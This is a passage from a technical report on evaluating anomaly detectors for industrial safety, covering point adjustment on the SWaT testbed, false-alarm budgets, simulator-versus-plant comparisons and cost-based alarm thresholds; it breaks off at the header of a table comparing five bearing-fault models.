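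EPA also counted an event as detected if the alert came within an hour after the last contaminated reading. Such an alert could still help a utility trace the water and warn its customers, but it would come too late to keep the water from passing the station.

### The SWaT testbed

The Secure Water Treatment testbed, or SWaT, is a working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It cleans 5 gallons of water a minute in six stages, which include chemical dosing, fine filtration and reverse osmosis (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017, *A Dataset to Support Research*). The researchers ran it for 11 days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves) once a second. The plant ran normally for seven days. Over the next four, the researchers attacked it through its control network, usually by interfering with a single sensor or actuator. The attacks lasted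 from a few minutes to an hour.

A typical learned detector trains on the seven normal days to predict or reproduce the readings. Its score for each moment is the size of its error. Researchers then test it on the four days with attacks.

The number of attacks in the SWaT dataset is unclear. Goh and colleagues count 36, while *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page from iTrust, the centre that distributes the data, gives 41. A detector that caught 30 attacks would have a miss rate of 17% on the first count and 27% on the second.

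The labels come from a log of when each attack started and ended, but the physical effects did not match those times. Goh and colleagues note that some attacks took a while to have any effect. One 12-minute attack disturbed a tank so much that its readings took nearly two hours to settle. If a detector kept flagging this disturbance after the logged end of the attack, those correct alarms would be counted as false.

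### How point adjustment works

Many of the high scores on SWaT and similar data depend on a step called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an event, the evaluator counts every moment of that event as flagged. The evaluator does not change the detector's output outside the events.

Take a detector that ignores the sensors and flags 1% of all moments at random. The chance that it flags at least one moment of a 300-moment event is

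$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.95$$

On average it flags only 3 of the 300 moments, but point adjustment gives it credit for all 300 in about 95% of events.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a test record has one reading a second and contains ten events of 300 seconds each and 22,000 normal seconds. A trained detector catches seven of the events. In each of the seven, it starts flagging after two minutes and continues until the event ends. It also raises two false alarms that last 22 seconds in total. The table compares the trained detector's results with the expected values for the random detector.

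| Measure | Random detector | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 by moment | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| F1 by moment after point adjustment | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Events flagged, of 10 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Separate false alarms | about 220 | 2 |
| F1 by event | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Events flagged within the first minute, of 10 | 4.5 | 0 |

Point adjustment gives the random detector the higher score, although it raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. The score is inflated because one lucky flag during an event counts as 300 correct moments, while a flag at any other time counts as only one false moment.

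### Random scores and untrained models

Kim, Choi and colleagues proved in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that this problem is general. Point adjustment can add correct detections but never false alarms, so it can only raise the F1 score. They showed that random scores can reach an adjusted F1 close to 1 with a suitable threshold, unless the events are short. Events in the common test collections generally last 100 to 5,000 time steps, which is long enough for this to happen.

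They then compared random scores with seven published methods on five datasets and found that the random scores could beat most of the trained models. On data from a second Singapore testbed, which distributes water, no method in their summary chart beat random scores after adjustment.

Adjusted scores are a fair guide only if methods with a high adjusted F1 also tend to have a high ordinary F1. On SWaT, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of −0.59 between the two scores and a rank correlation of only 0.07, so a method's rank on one score barely predicted its rank on the other. These figures come from only a handful of methods, but they don't support choosing a detector by its adjusted score.

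Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained neural network with random weights. Without point adjustment, its F1 score was comparable to those of the trained models. The untrained network's output stays close to zero, so its error is roughly the size of the input, and a sensor reading that jumps gets a high anomaly score. A fixed limit on each sensor would catch many of the same jumps. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report an untrained model's score beside that of any new detector.

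### Scoring by moment, event or delay

The original argument for point adjustment was that one alert during an event is enough for people to act. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the same reason in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, and it is a good one. An operator who gets an alarm early in a three-hour event doesn't need it to sound for the rest of the event, but the detector would still lose points for stopping under a score that counts every moment.

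Imperfect labels can also distort scores. When Kim and colleagues plotted the SWaT data, some moments labelled as attacks looked more like normal operation than like the other attacks. A detector that fails to flag those moments may lose points for missing something that isn't visible in the readings.

EPA counted each contamination event once, as detected or missed, and each false alarm once, however long it lasted. Scoring each moment separately would rate a system that raised a two-hour false alarm once a month the same as one that raised a two-minute false alarm twice a day. Both spend two hours a month in false alarm, but the second interrupts staff 60 times as often. EPA therefore reported false alarms per week, which a utility can compare with the time its staff have to respond.

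Scoring by event also prevents one long detected event from hiding many missed short ones. Suppose a record contains 36 attacks and the longest accounts for half of all the attack moments. A detector that catches only that one has a recall of 50% by moment but misses 35 of the 36 attacks. Something similar can happen on SWaT. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, a 2025 re-evaluation, plotted the scores of several models over the whole test record. Two models trained without labelled attacks responded noticeably only to one prolonged attack and missed most of the others. Models trained on labelled attacks clearly detected a shorter attack that those two had missed.

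An event score still says nothing about whether the alarm came in time. For safety, an alarm after the last moment for action is a miss, so the miss rate should be

$$1 - \frac{\text{events flagged before the deadline}}{\text{all events}}$$

The deadline for an alert depends on the plant. If contaminated water would reach the first customers in 90 minutes, and staff need 30 minutes to check the alert and close the valves, the alert must come within 60 minutes. An alert after 22 readings would be in time at a station that reports every two minutes but hours late at one that reports every 20 minutes. In the invented test above, the trained detector caught seven events, but if operators needed the alarm within a minute, its miss rate would be 100%.

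The calculation of accident frequency should use this miss rate. The rate means little without the false-alarm rate at which the evaluator measured it, since the random detector caught almost half the events within a minute. Evaluators can therefore set a limit on false alarms before they measure detection.

*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports one score that counts an event as detected only if an alarm comes within five time steps of its start. Five steps would be five seconds on SWaT and 100 minutes at EPA's slowest station, so what the limit means for safety depends on the length of a time step.

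*Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still uses point adjustment, on the grounds that industrial anomalies tend to last for a while and the exact moments matter less. It also reports a version with a maximum delay. In its example, a detector first flags a four-moment event at the third moment. Ordinary adjustment credits all four moments, while the delay-limited version credits none. The limits range from 3 to 150 time steps, depending on the dataset, and reflect how noisy the data and labels are. Such limits are sensible for comparing algorithms, but they don't show whether a plant's operators would have had time to act.

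A study of rain gauges presents detection delay more usefully. A blocked gauge reports zero rainfall, which is also the correct reading on most days, so a detector has to compare it with neighbouring gauges and wait for evidence. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, fixed the share of blocked gauges that a method may miss, then plotted the method's false-alarm rate against its detection delay. A plant manager who knows how quickly a fault must be detected could use such a graph to find the false-alarm rate at that delay.

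### Replacements for point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule called PA%K, which credits a detector with a whole event only if it flags more than K per cent of the event's moments. With K at 20, the random detector above would need to flag more than 60 of the 300 moments and would almost never get this credit. But the rule also denies it to a detector that raises one brief, correct alarm at the start of an event, even though that alarm may be all an operator needs. A high PA%K score does not guarantee that training helped, either. *Unraveling the "Anomaly" in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) tested a common type of neural network on SWaT and found that an untrained copy could score higher than the trained one.

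Other replacements change how timing affects credit. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) gives less credit the later a detector finds an event. This encourages early detection, but because the credit falls gradually, an alarm that arrives after the deadline can still earn some. *PATE* (2024) gives credit according to how close a detector's flags are to the event, and consistently ranked random scores last in its own examples.

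In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) noted that most of the evidence for the replacement measures came from the people who had proposed them, and tested the measures independently on six public data collections, which did not include SWaT. The test compared detectors that had no information about the events with the best of six real detectors. A measure failed on a data series if an uninformed detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score. When the uninformed detectors had a single random attempt, none of the replacement measures failed on more than about 12% of the series in any collection.

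The results changed when Lyu let the uninformed detectors try repeatedly and kept only the best score. A researcher can do the same, even unintentionally, by training a model from many random starting points and publishing the best run. With 41 attempts, a measure called affiliation F1 failed on 98% of the series in the largest collection. Measures based on the ROC curve failed on 60% to 64%. Most of those based on precision and recall failed on 14% or fewer, because when events are rare, random flags almost always have low precision. They did worse on one of the other collections, so no measure was safe on all of them. Lyu recommends that researchers state how many runs they tried.

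Affiliation F1 has a more direct safety problem because it rewards flags that are near an event. Lyu found that flags off by four times the typical event length still got almost full marks. If events typically last five minutes, an alarm could be 20 minutes late and still score that well.

By 2025 there were more than 20 measures. Yang and colleagues sort them by purpose, such as rewarding early detection, tolerating imprecise labels or limiting the cost of checking false alarms, and argue that the right choice depends on the task. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) uses mathematics to list properties a good measure should have, including some about the timing of alarms. Both papers help researchers avoid a bad measure, but a plant with one hazard and a known deadline can simply list the events, note when the first alarm came for each, and count the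 false alarms per week.

How researchers divide the data also affects whether published results can be compared. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scores some models on single moments of the SWaT record and another on overlapping time windows, where a window counts as an attack if any moment in it does. It warns that the two sets of results use different units. For most of its models, it also pools the normal and attack readings before splitting them into training and test sets. Readings from one attack can then end up in both sets and inflate the score, as can happen with the simulated reactor upsets that Sudarshan and Seider split at random.

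## The same detectors on a simulator and on a real plant

A detector can get a fair score on one process and miss far more faults on another. Most published scores come from simulators, because chemical companies seldom release their process data. Researchers usually use the Tennessee Eastman process, which Alhazmi also used to test language models. Downs and Vogel published it in 1993, according to Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*. It is a mathematical model of an imaginary chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. Researchers can introduce a fault into the model and record how every instrument would respond.

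In two studies, detection was generally worse on real equipment than on this simulator. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested 11 detectors on the simulator and on a liquid-sodium test loop. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods on the simulator and on a small distillation plant.

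### Eleven detectors and nine kinds of abnormal reading

The sodium loop has 143 channels (sensor readings and control commands), and the simulator has 53. Blakely trained the detectors separately for each process, using only undisturbed records, and then altered copies of normal records to see whether the detectors would flag the changes.

The detectors belong to four families: classical, neural, dependency and causal. The classical methods use long-established statistics and include principal component analysis (PCA) and change-point detection. PCA finds the patterns in which sensors usually move together, rebuilds each set of readings from those patterns and uses the error as its score. Change-point detection scores how fast each channel is changing. The neural family consists of an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the readings with a neural network, and an LSTM, which forecasts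 the next readings from earlier ones. The dependency and causal families learn how channels influence one another and check whether those relationships still hold.

Blakely created nine kinds of abnormal reading to imitate the effects of cyberattacks. The simulator lacks the equipment for two of them, which leaves seven for the comparison. The same software produced these readings for both processes and scaled them to each channel's range. In earlier comparisons each process had its own faults, so a detector's low score on a real plant could simply mean that the plant's faults were harder to detect.

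Each disturbance had four levels of severity. Blakely's main results use the second level, at which readings often lie far from normal but never leave the channel's range, so a fixed-limit alarm set at the ends of that range cannot detect them. Even at the highest level, such an alarm typically flagged only about 11% of the abnormal moments, although it raised no false alarms.

### A budget of three false alarms a day

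A false-alarm budget is the highest false-alarm rate that a control room agrees to accept, fixed before anyone measures detection. The evaluator sets the threshold so that no more than this share of normal moments score above it, then counts how many abnormal moments score above the same threshold. This prevents a detector from achieving high recall by raising false alarms that the published score does not show.

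A detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day. The two budgets that Blakely discusses therefore allow

$$2{,}880 \times 0.001 \approx 3 \quad \text{and} \quad 2{,}880 \times 0.01 \approx 29$$

false alarms a day. Blakely reports the main results at 0.1% and leaves each site to decide what its operators can tolerate. Under the alarm targets described earlier, an operator should receive fewer than 288 alarms a day on average. One detector would use 1% of that allowance at the stricter budget and 10% at the looser one.

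Three false alarms a day is still more than 1,000 a year. If the plant has one real event a year and the detector catches it, about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real, a far lower share than in the pipeline examples. To give only one false alarm a month, the detector could wrongly flag just 1 in 86,400 normal moments. Engineers would need many months of normal records to check such a low rate.

The same false-alarm percentage can also mean different workloads. The LSTM produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores every moment, so at 0.1% it would raise about one false alarm a week, while the other detector would raise about three a day. If the LSTM were also allowed three a day, its threshold could flag 2% of its normal scores, and it would probably detect more. A control room should therefore set its limit in false alarms per day and convert it to a percentage for each detector.

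### Results at the strict budget

The table shows the share of abnormal moments that the best detector in each of two families flagged at the 0.1% budget.

| Kind of abnormal reading | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural | Plant, classical | Plant, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift with gaps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1% |
| Noisier, less precise readings | 100% | 79% | 100% | 0% |
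| Steady offset in related channels | 100% | 41% | 100% | 2% |
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| Small changes to control settings | 100% | 1% | 100% | 12% |
| Old readings repeated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several temperature sensors shifted together | – | – | 100% | 12% |
| Sensors frozen at an abnormal value | – | – | 100% | 10% |

On the simulator, the best classical detector flagged every abnormal moment in six of the seven disturbances. The neural family did well on two disturbances and moderately well on a third. On the plant, the neural family flagged more than 10% of abnormal moments in only four of nine disturbances. Two of those four results round to 10%, and the highest was 12%. Neither the classical nor the neural family flagged the repeated readings on either process.

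The decline was very uneven. The classical family reached 100% on seven of the nine plant disturbances. Of the disturbances common to the plant and the simulator, it did much worse on the plant only for oscillating flow. The dependency family reached at least 84% on five simulator disturbances, but on the plant it detected only the noisier readings well and flagged at most 2% of the moments in any other disturbance. The causal family also lost most of its detection on several disturbances.

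These figures are based on flagged moments rather than noticed events, so they cannot be used directly as the miss rate in an accident calculation. An hour-long event contains 120 moments, and a detector that flags 12% of them raises about 14 flags, which may be enough to alert an operator.

The comparison also favours the classical family because Blakely took the best member for each disturbance, and the classical family has four members while the neural family has two. A plant might have to run all four classical detectors to match the results in the table. If each used the full 0.1% budget, together they could raise up to 12 false alarms a day.

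### Why the rates may have fallen

The study cannot show that the move from simulated to real data caused the decline, because the two processes also differ. The simulator represents a chemical plant, while the real facility is a sodium loop with nearly three times as many channels, and either difference could explain the lower rates. Blakely points out that all the altered channels carried measurements such as temperature, pressure, flow and level, or the commands that control them, which makes the processes more comparable. To separate the effect of real data from the effect of a different process, researchers would need to test the detectors on a real plant and on a simulator of that same plant.

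Some of the study's settings may also have disadvantaged the neural detectors. Blakely gave each detector the same configuration on both processes and did not tune the neural networks. The autoencoder and LSTM, like two of the classical detectors, average the 30 highest channel scores, which is more than half of the simulator's channels but only a fifth of the plant's. The autoencoder's results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A plant that retrains such a model on the same data could therefore get a noticeably different detector.

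The test periods also lay inside the training period, and the thresholds came from data the detectors had already processed. Models usually fit familiar data better than new data, so the same thresholds could allow more than three false alarms a day in service. Blakely did not measure this effect, which may differ between simple and complex models.

The plant was also running steadily in 96.4% of its 2,796 labelled segments, and none was a start-up or shutdown. Blakely expects neural detectors to outperform classical ones in a plant that often changes state, where a simple statistical description of one steady state no longer fits. The results therefore support using classical detectors for steady processes like these two, but provide little evidence about a plant that starts and stops every day.

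Finally, the disturbances were artificial. When Blakely changed a recorded command, the rest of the record did not change as it would have in a working plant. None of the disturbances was adapted to the detectors, so the results do not show how well the detectors would cope with an attacker who knew about the detectors.

### Offsets, frozen sensors and repeated readings

The best detector for one kind of fault can be useless for another, depending on what it measures. Change-point detection combines the difference between successive readings, the change in that difference, and the recent variance. If a fault adds a constant c to every reading, the differences stay the same:

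$$(x_t + c) - (x_{t-1} + c) = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

The variance does not change either. Blakely compared detectors on such faults using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random abnormal moment scores higher than a random normal one. For the steady offset on the plant, change-point detection had an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing, at every level of severity. If a real offset began suddenly, the detector might flag the initial jump, but there would be no further change to detect once the readings settled at their new level.

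A frozen sensor is even harder for change-point detection. A healthy sensor always shows some noise, while a frozen one stops changing, so the detector gives it a lower score than normal data. Its AUC on this fault was between 0.440 and 0.447, although it reached 1.000 on four other disturbances on the plant. PCA had an AUC of 1.0000 on the frozen sensors because it compares levels, and the sensors had frozen far from their usual values.

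The faulty gauge at Buncefield would have been harder for both methods to detect, because its reading froze at an ordinary level. Engineers could add a rule that raises an alarm when a reading varies too little, although an idle tank would also trigger it.

A high AUC does not guarantee useful detection at a strict false-alarm budget. The autoencoder had an AUC of 0.9652 on the frozen sensors, yet the best neural detector flagged only about 10% of the abnormal moments at the 0.1% budget. An abnormal moment that scores above 97% of normal ones contributes almost as much to the AUC as one that scores above all of them, but the detector does not flag it at this budget because the threshold lies above 99.9% of normal scores.

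### Choosing detectors that fail differently

These blind spots affect which detectors a plant should combine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant expects 100 events, of which 60 shift the level of a reading and 40 make it vary more. A level detector catches 54 of the level events and a change detector catches 36 of the variability events, but neither catches any events of the other kind. A second level detector performs as well as the first, and the two miss level events independently.

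| Detectors in use | Level events caught, of 60 | Variability events caught, of 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level detector | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| One change detector | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Two level detectors | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| One level and one change detector | 54 | 36 | 90 |

An engineer who ranked the detectors by their totals would reject the change detector, even though it is much the better one to pair with the first level detector. The engineer should instead compare results fault by fault. Blakely likewise warns that a few classical detectors are enough only if they do not all measure the same kind of quantity.

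Each added detector also raises false alarms. To keep the total false-alarm rate of two detectors within 0.1%, the plant can allow each one 0.05%, or about 1.4 false alarms a day. The stricter thresholds will reduce detection somewhat, so a second detector that catches only five more events may not be worth including.

None of the families detected the repeated readings, so combining families would not help. Each repeated reading was genuine and normal when the plant first recorded it, so a detector that looks only for unusual values has nothing to flag. Protecting against this kind of false reading requires evidence from outside the affected data, such as a separate instrument with its own connection to the control room. A safety instrumented system with its own sensors could still act on the plant's real condition.

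### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

Hartung and colleagues compared more methods, 26 deep-learning and four classical, but set no fixed limit on false alarms. They tested the methods on the simulator and on two real processes, the separation of butanol from water and the purification of a fuel additive. Both processes ran on the same small plant in Straubing, Germany, although Blakely describes them as two pilot plants. Muraleedharan and colleagues recorded data from the plant's 38 sensors, generally every 30 seconds, and removed the start-up and shutdown periods. They caused some faults by hand and identified others by inspecting the data.

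The *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) adds results from runs with plain water. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for all 30 methods, the best F1 score, and the F1 rank of two neural networks.

| Data | Average AUPRC | Best F1 | Rank of LSTM-VAE | Rank of LSTM-2S2-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.906 | 0.911 | 1 | 28 |
| Butanol and water | 0.376 | 0.624 | 23 | 1 |
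| Fuel additive | 0.491 | 0.718 | 1 | 28 |
| Water | 0.216 | 0.531 | 13 | 1 |

On the butanol data, the method that had ranked best on the simulator came 23rd, and one that had ranked among the worst came first. Rankings also depended on the score used. On the fuel-additive data, the GenAD method had the highest AUPRC but came 29th by F1. Classical methods again did fairly well, with the highest average AUPRC of any group across the three real data sets, although the differences between groups were small.

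Some of the fall in scores may come from the measures themselves. The AUPRC of a random detector is roughly the share of moments that are abnormal, so it is higher on data with more faults. The F1 score can also rise with the share of faults. A detector that flagged every moment would score 0.89 if 80% of the moments were faulty, but only 0.33 if 20% were. The supporting information shows one simulated run in which every moment counts as faulty and a real run in which only a limited period does. If the rest of the data follow this pattern, the simulator scores would be higher even if the detectors worked equally well on both. Results at a fixed false-alarm budget would avoid this problem, because neither the false-alarm rate nor recall depends on the share of faulty moments.

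In an earlier test on the plant, Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues (2024) compared 22 methods on water runs in *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data*. MTAD-GAT performed best, although it had ranked 21st in a simulator study, *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023). Its F1 score on water was 0.91 in the 2024 test but 0.48 in the 2026 test, which suggests that the choice of test runs and procedure can matter as much as the choice of model.

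Blakely found more agreement between rankings than Hartung and colleagues did. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of the pairs of detectors changed order between the simulator and the sodium loop. The overall correlation was positive, but its statistical significance depended on how Blakely combined the results. Rankings agreed better between the two processes than between different disturbances on the same process. This may explain why Hartung and colleagues found less stable rankings, since their faults changed along with the process. A simulator may therefore help engineers decide which detectors to try first, but only if it reproduces the kinds of fault they expect.

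The distillation study shares Blakely's main limitation, since it compares a simulated chemical plant with a different kind of real equipment. Its three real data sets also come from one small plant in steady operation. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) released the first collection of real chemical-process data for testing anomaly detectors, which may lead to more varied evidence. The collection includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF.

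### How distribution shift causes misses

Blakely trained the plant detectors on the plant's own data, so their low detection rates did not come from transferring a model trained on the simulator. If a company did transfer such a model, distribution shift would be an additional cause of misses. Distribution shift can also occur within one plant after a change of raw material, a repair or the introduction of a new product.

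The shift from simulator to real plant often shows up first as false alarms. Suppose a fault raises a temperature by 3 degrees, and normal readings in the simulator follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A threshold set about 1.5 degrees above the average flags only 0.1% of normal readings and almost every faulty one. If the standard deviation on the real plant is 2 degrees, about 22% of normal readings exceed the same threshold. At one reading every 30 seconds, that is more than 600 false flags a day.

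Engineers can restore the 0.1% budget by raising the threshold to about 6.2 degrees. But the share of faulty readings that the detector flags is

$$1 - \Phi\left(3.09 - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where δ is the size of the fault, σ is the standard deviation of normal readings, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. This share falls from 99.8% in the simulator to about 6% on the plant. The fault has not changed, but the greater noise now hides it.

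According to *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026), a change in operating conditions can produce errors that look the same as those from a real fault. Training on every operating condition reduces these false alarms but widens what the model accepts as normal. If a temperature of 100 degrees is normal for one product and 120 degrees for another, a model that does not know which product is running may accept 120 degrees for both.

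Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested autoencoder detectors on an extended version of the Tennessee Eastman simulator. They trained one autoencoder on three product grades together and a separate one for each grade. They then changed the grade without signalling the change to the detectors, to imitate a fault that makes one product's readings resemble another's. For one of the changes, the combined model flagged only 2 of 9 runs, while the grade-specific models flagged every change.

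The advantage was smaller for ordinary faults, where the average F1 score rose from 0.46 to 0.53. Islam and Carden also chose loose thresholds that would flag 5% of normal readings, or 24 a day at one reading every three minutes. Grade-specific models have a drawback similar to the wrong-state problem in the nuclear alarm filter. The detector has to be set to the product the plant is making, so a planned change of product will set off a false alarm if nobody updates the setting.

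Some detectors instead adapt automatically to new data. *TARD* (2025) proposes continual adaptation because operating conditions keep changing, so adjusting a model once may not be enough. However, *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) warns that an adaptive model can mistake a failure for a harmless change and learn to treat it as normal. The detector could then stop raising alarms about a bearing that is slowly failing.

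Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues addressed this with data from a simulator of a steel rolling mill. Their system detects a change in the data, adapts the model, and then shows an operator how each sensor's influence on the model has changed. In their example of a worn bearing, the influence of one electric-current reading changed when the failure began. The operator can compare this with repair records and the production schedule before deciding whether the change is harmless. For a safety alarm, a plant could also keep the old model in service until someone confirms that a planned change explains the new data.

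## Choosing a model and a threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

Blakely's budget of three false alarms a day sets a detector's threshold regardless of how much harm a miss would do. Engineers who can estimate that harm, even roughly, can derive the threshold from their estimate. The estimate also affects which model they should buy, because a model that misses little suits some plants and one that rarely raises a false alarm suits others.

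### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a learned detector estimates that a fault is present with probability p. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss, C_FN. Raising the alarm is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

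If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs ten times as much, the threshold is 1/11, or 0.091, so an alarm can be the right decision even if it is probably false. The general rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan noted that the costs need not be in money and that multiplying both by the same number changes no decision, so a plant needs only their ratio.

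The costs of a miss and a false alarm must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found a mistake in the costs supplied with a well-known set of loan data, which included a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow was the same in both cases. In a plant, an inspection costs the same whether or not the fault is real, so the cost of a miss is the cost of the damage minus the cost of the inspection that a correct alarm would have required.

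The damage from a miss also depends on the other protection layers. For example, an accident might cost £100 million and a false alarm £1,000. If an automatic shutdown behind the alarm fails 1 time in 100, a miss costs £1 million on average, and the cost ratio is about 1,000. Without the shutdown, the ratio is about 100,000. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) makes the same point about factories. If a second inspection will catch a defective product, the first can be set mainly to avoid needless waste, but if products leave the factory after one check, misses matter more.

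### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. Of the hours that a calibrated detector gives a 9% chance of a fault, about 9% are faulty. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that are not calibrated. Elkan's example is naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly but give scores too close to 0 or 1. Suppose such a model gives a score of 0.02 to hours with a true fault probability of 0.15. At a cost ratio of 10, the alarm threshold is 0.091, so those hours should trigger an alarm, but their score is too low and the detector misses every fault among them.

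Training data can distort the scores too, because engineers often train a model on a much higher share of faults than it will meet in service. Elkan derived a correction, which is simplest to write in odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Here b is the base rate in the training data, b′ is the base rate in service, and p′ is the corrected probability. If half the training records were faulty but only one hour in 10,000 is faulty in service, a score of 0.99 becomes a probability of about 0.01. The correction assumes that faults and normal operation still look as they did in training, so it does not account for other kinds of distribution shift.

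Engineers sometimes account for the costs by changing the training data instead, for example by keeping only a tenth of the normal records when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Elkan worked out the correct proportions but argued that changing them has little effect on several standard methods. He recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the cost-based threshold.

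*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested the rule on alerts about possible network attacks, assuming that a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a simple statistical model missed 23,693 attacks and raised 12,959 false alarms. With calibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.091, it missed 2,286 attacks and raised 20,396 false alarms, which reduced the total cost by 83%. Chowdhury and Tanvir changed the calibration and the threshold together, so the comparison does not separate their effects. They also simulated the analysts' decisions, and real analysts might not have acted on every extra alert.

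Teaching slides by SLDS LMU, a machine-learning group at the University of Munich, recommend measuring the cost at many thresholds on validation data and choosing the one with the lowest cost. In their example on loan applicants, that threshold was far from the theoretical one. This method corrects for an imperfect model, but it needs enough recorded faults, because with only five, a single unusual fault could determine the threshold.

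### How rarity offsets cost

In this example, a detector makes a decision every hour in a plant where one hour in 10,000 is faulty. Each fault lasts one hour, so the plant has a fault about every 14 months, and the detector has only one chance to catch it. The detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in normal hours and on 3 in faulty hours.

With these curves, a score of x is e^(3x − 4.5) times as likely in a faulty hour as in a normal one. Multiplying that number by the odds of a fault before seeing the score, b/(1 − b), gives the odds afterwards. The cost rule calls for an alarm when those odds exceed 1/c, where c is the cost ratio. The best threshold is therefore

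$$x = 1.5 + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1-b}{b\,c}$$

For a cost ratio of 1,000, the fraction inside the logarithm is almost exactly 10, and the threshold is 2.27. That is 0.73 below the centre of the faulty scores, so the detector misses 23% of faulty hours. About 1.2% of normal hours score above the threshold, or 0.28 false alarms a day.

| Cost ratio | Best threshold | Faulty hours missed | False alarms a day |
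|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.80 | 79% | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 23% | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.73 | 1.2% | 5.6 |

When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the lowest-cost policy misses almost four faults in five. The plant has 9,999 normal hours for every faulty one, so even a small false-alarm rate would cost more than the misses it prevented. If a miss cost 9,999 times as much as a false alarm, its cost would offset the rarity of faults, and the threshold would lie halfway between the two curves.

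At a ratio of 100,000, cost outweighs rarity by ten to one, so the detector should raise an alarm even for some scores that are more typical of normal hours. Operators would then get more than 2,300 false alarms for each true one. In the £100 million example, removing the automatic shutdown would raise the ratio from 1,000 to 100,000 and false alarms from two a week to nearly six a day.

A better model reduces both missed faults and false alarms. If the two curves were four units apart instead of three, the best threshold for a ratio of 1,000 would miss 8% of faulty hours and give 0.12 false alarms a day.

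### Five models on one pair of bearings

Costs can also reverse the ranking of models, as shown by the results of Wang, Li and Shi (2026) in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*. They wanted to detect faults in a machine that had never failed by learning from a similar machine that had failed. Their vibration data came from two types of ball bearing, which other researchers had run to failure on the same laboratory rig at the same speed but under different loads.

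The models could use labelled examples of normal and faulty running from the first bearing, but only eight seconds of normal running from the second. Wang and colleagues tested them on the second bearing's next 32 seconds, cut into overlapping 0.05-second windows. They labelled each window by the bearing's condition two seconds later, to reward early warnings. About two-thirds of the test windows counted as faulty.

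All five models used the same basic neural network but learned in different ways:

- Source-Only learned from the first bearing alone.
- MMD-Only also reduced a statistical distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, between the network's internal descriptions of the two bearings.
- DANN trained against a second network that tried to tell the bearings apart, which pushed it towards features that both bearings shared.
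- DANN+MMD combined these two methods.
- ADANN, the proposed model, added a penalty for raising alarms on the second bearing's normal windows.

Wang and colleagues then calculated the cost per faulty window, in units of one miss:

$$C(\kappa) = \kappa\,\frac{R(1-P)}{P} + (1-R)$$

R is recall, P is precision, and κ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, the inverse of the cost ratio used here. The fraction is the number of false alarms per faulty window, and 1 − R is the share of faulty windows missed. The last row of the table adds a detector that raises an alarm on every window.

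| Model | Recall | Precision | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
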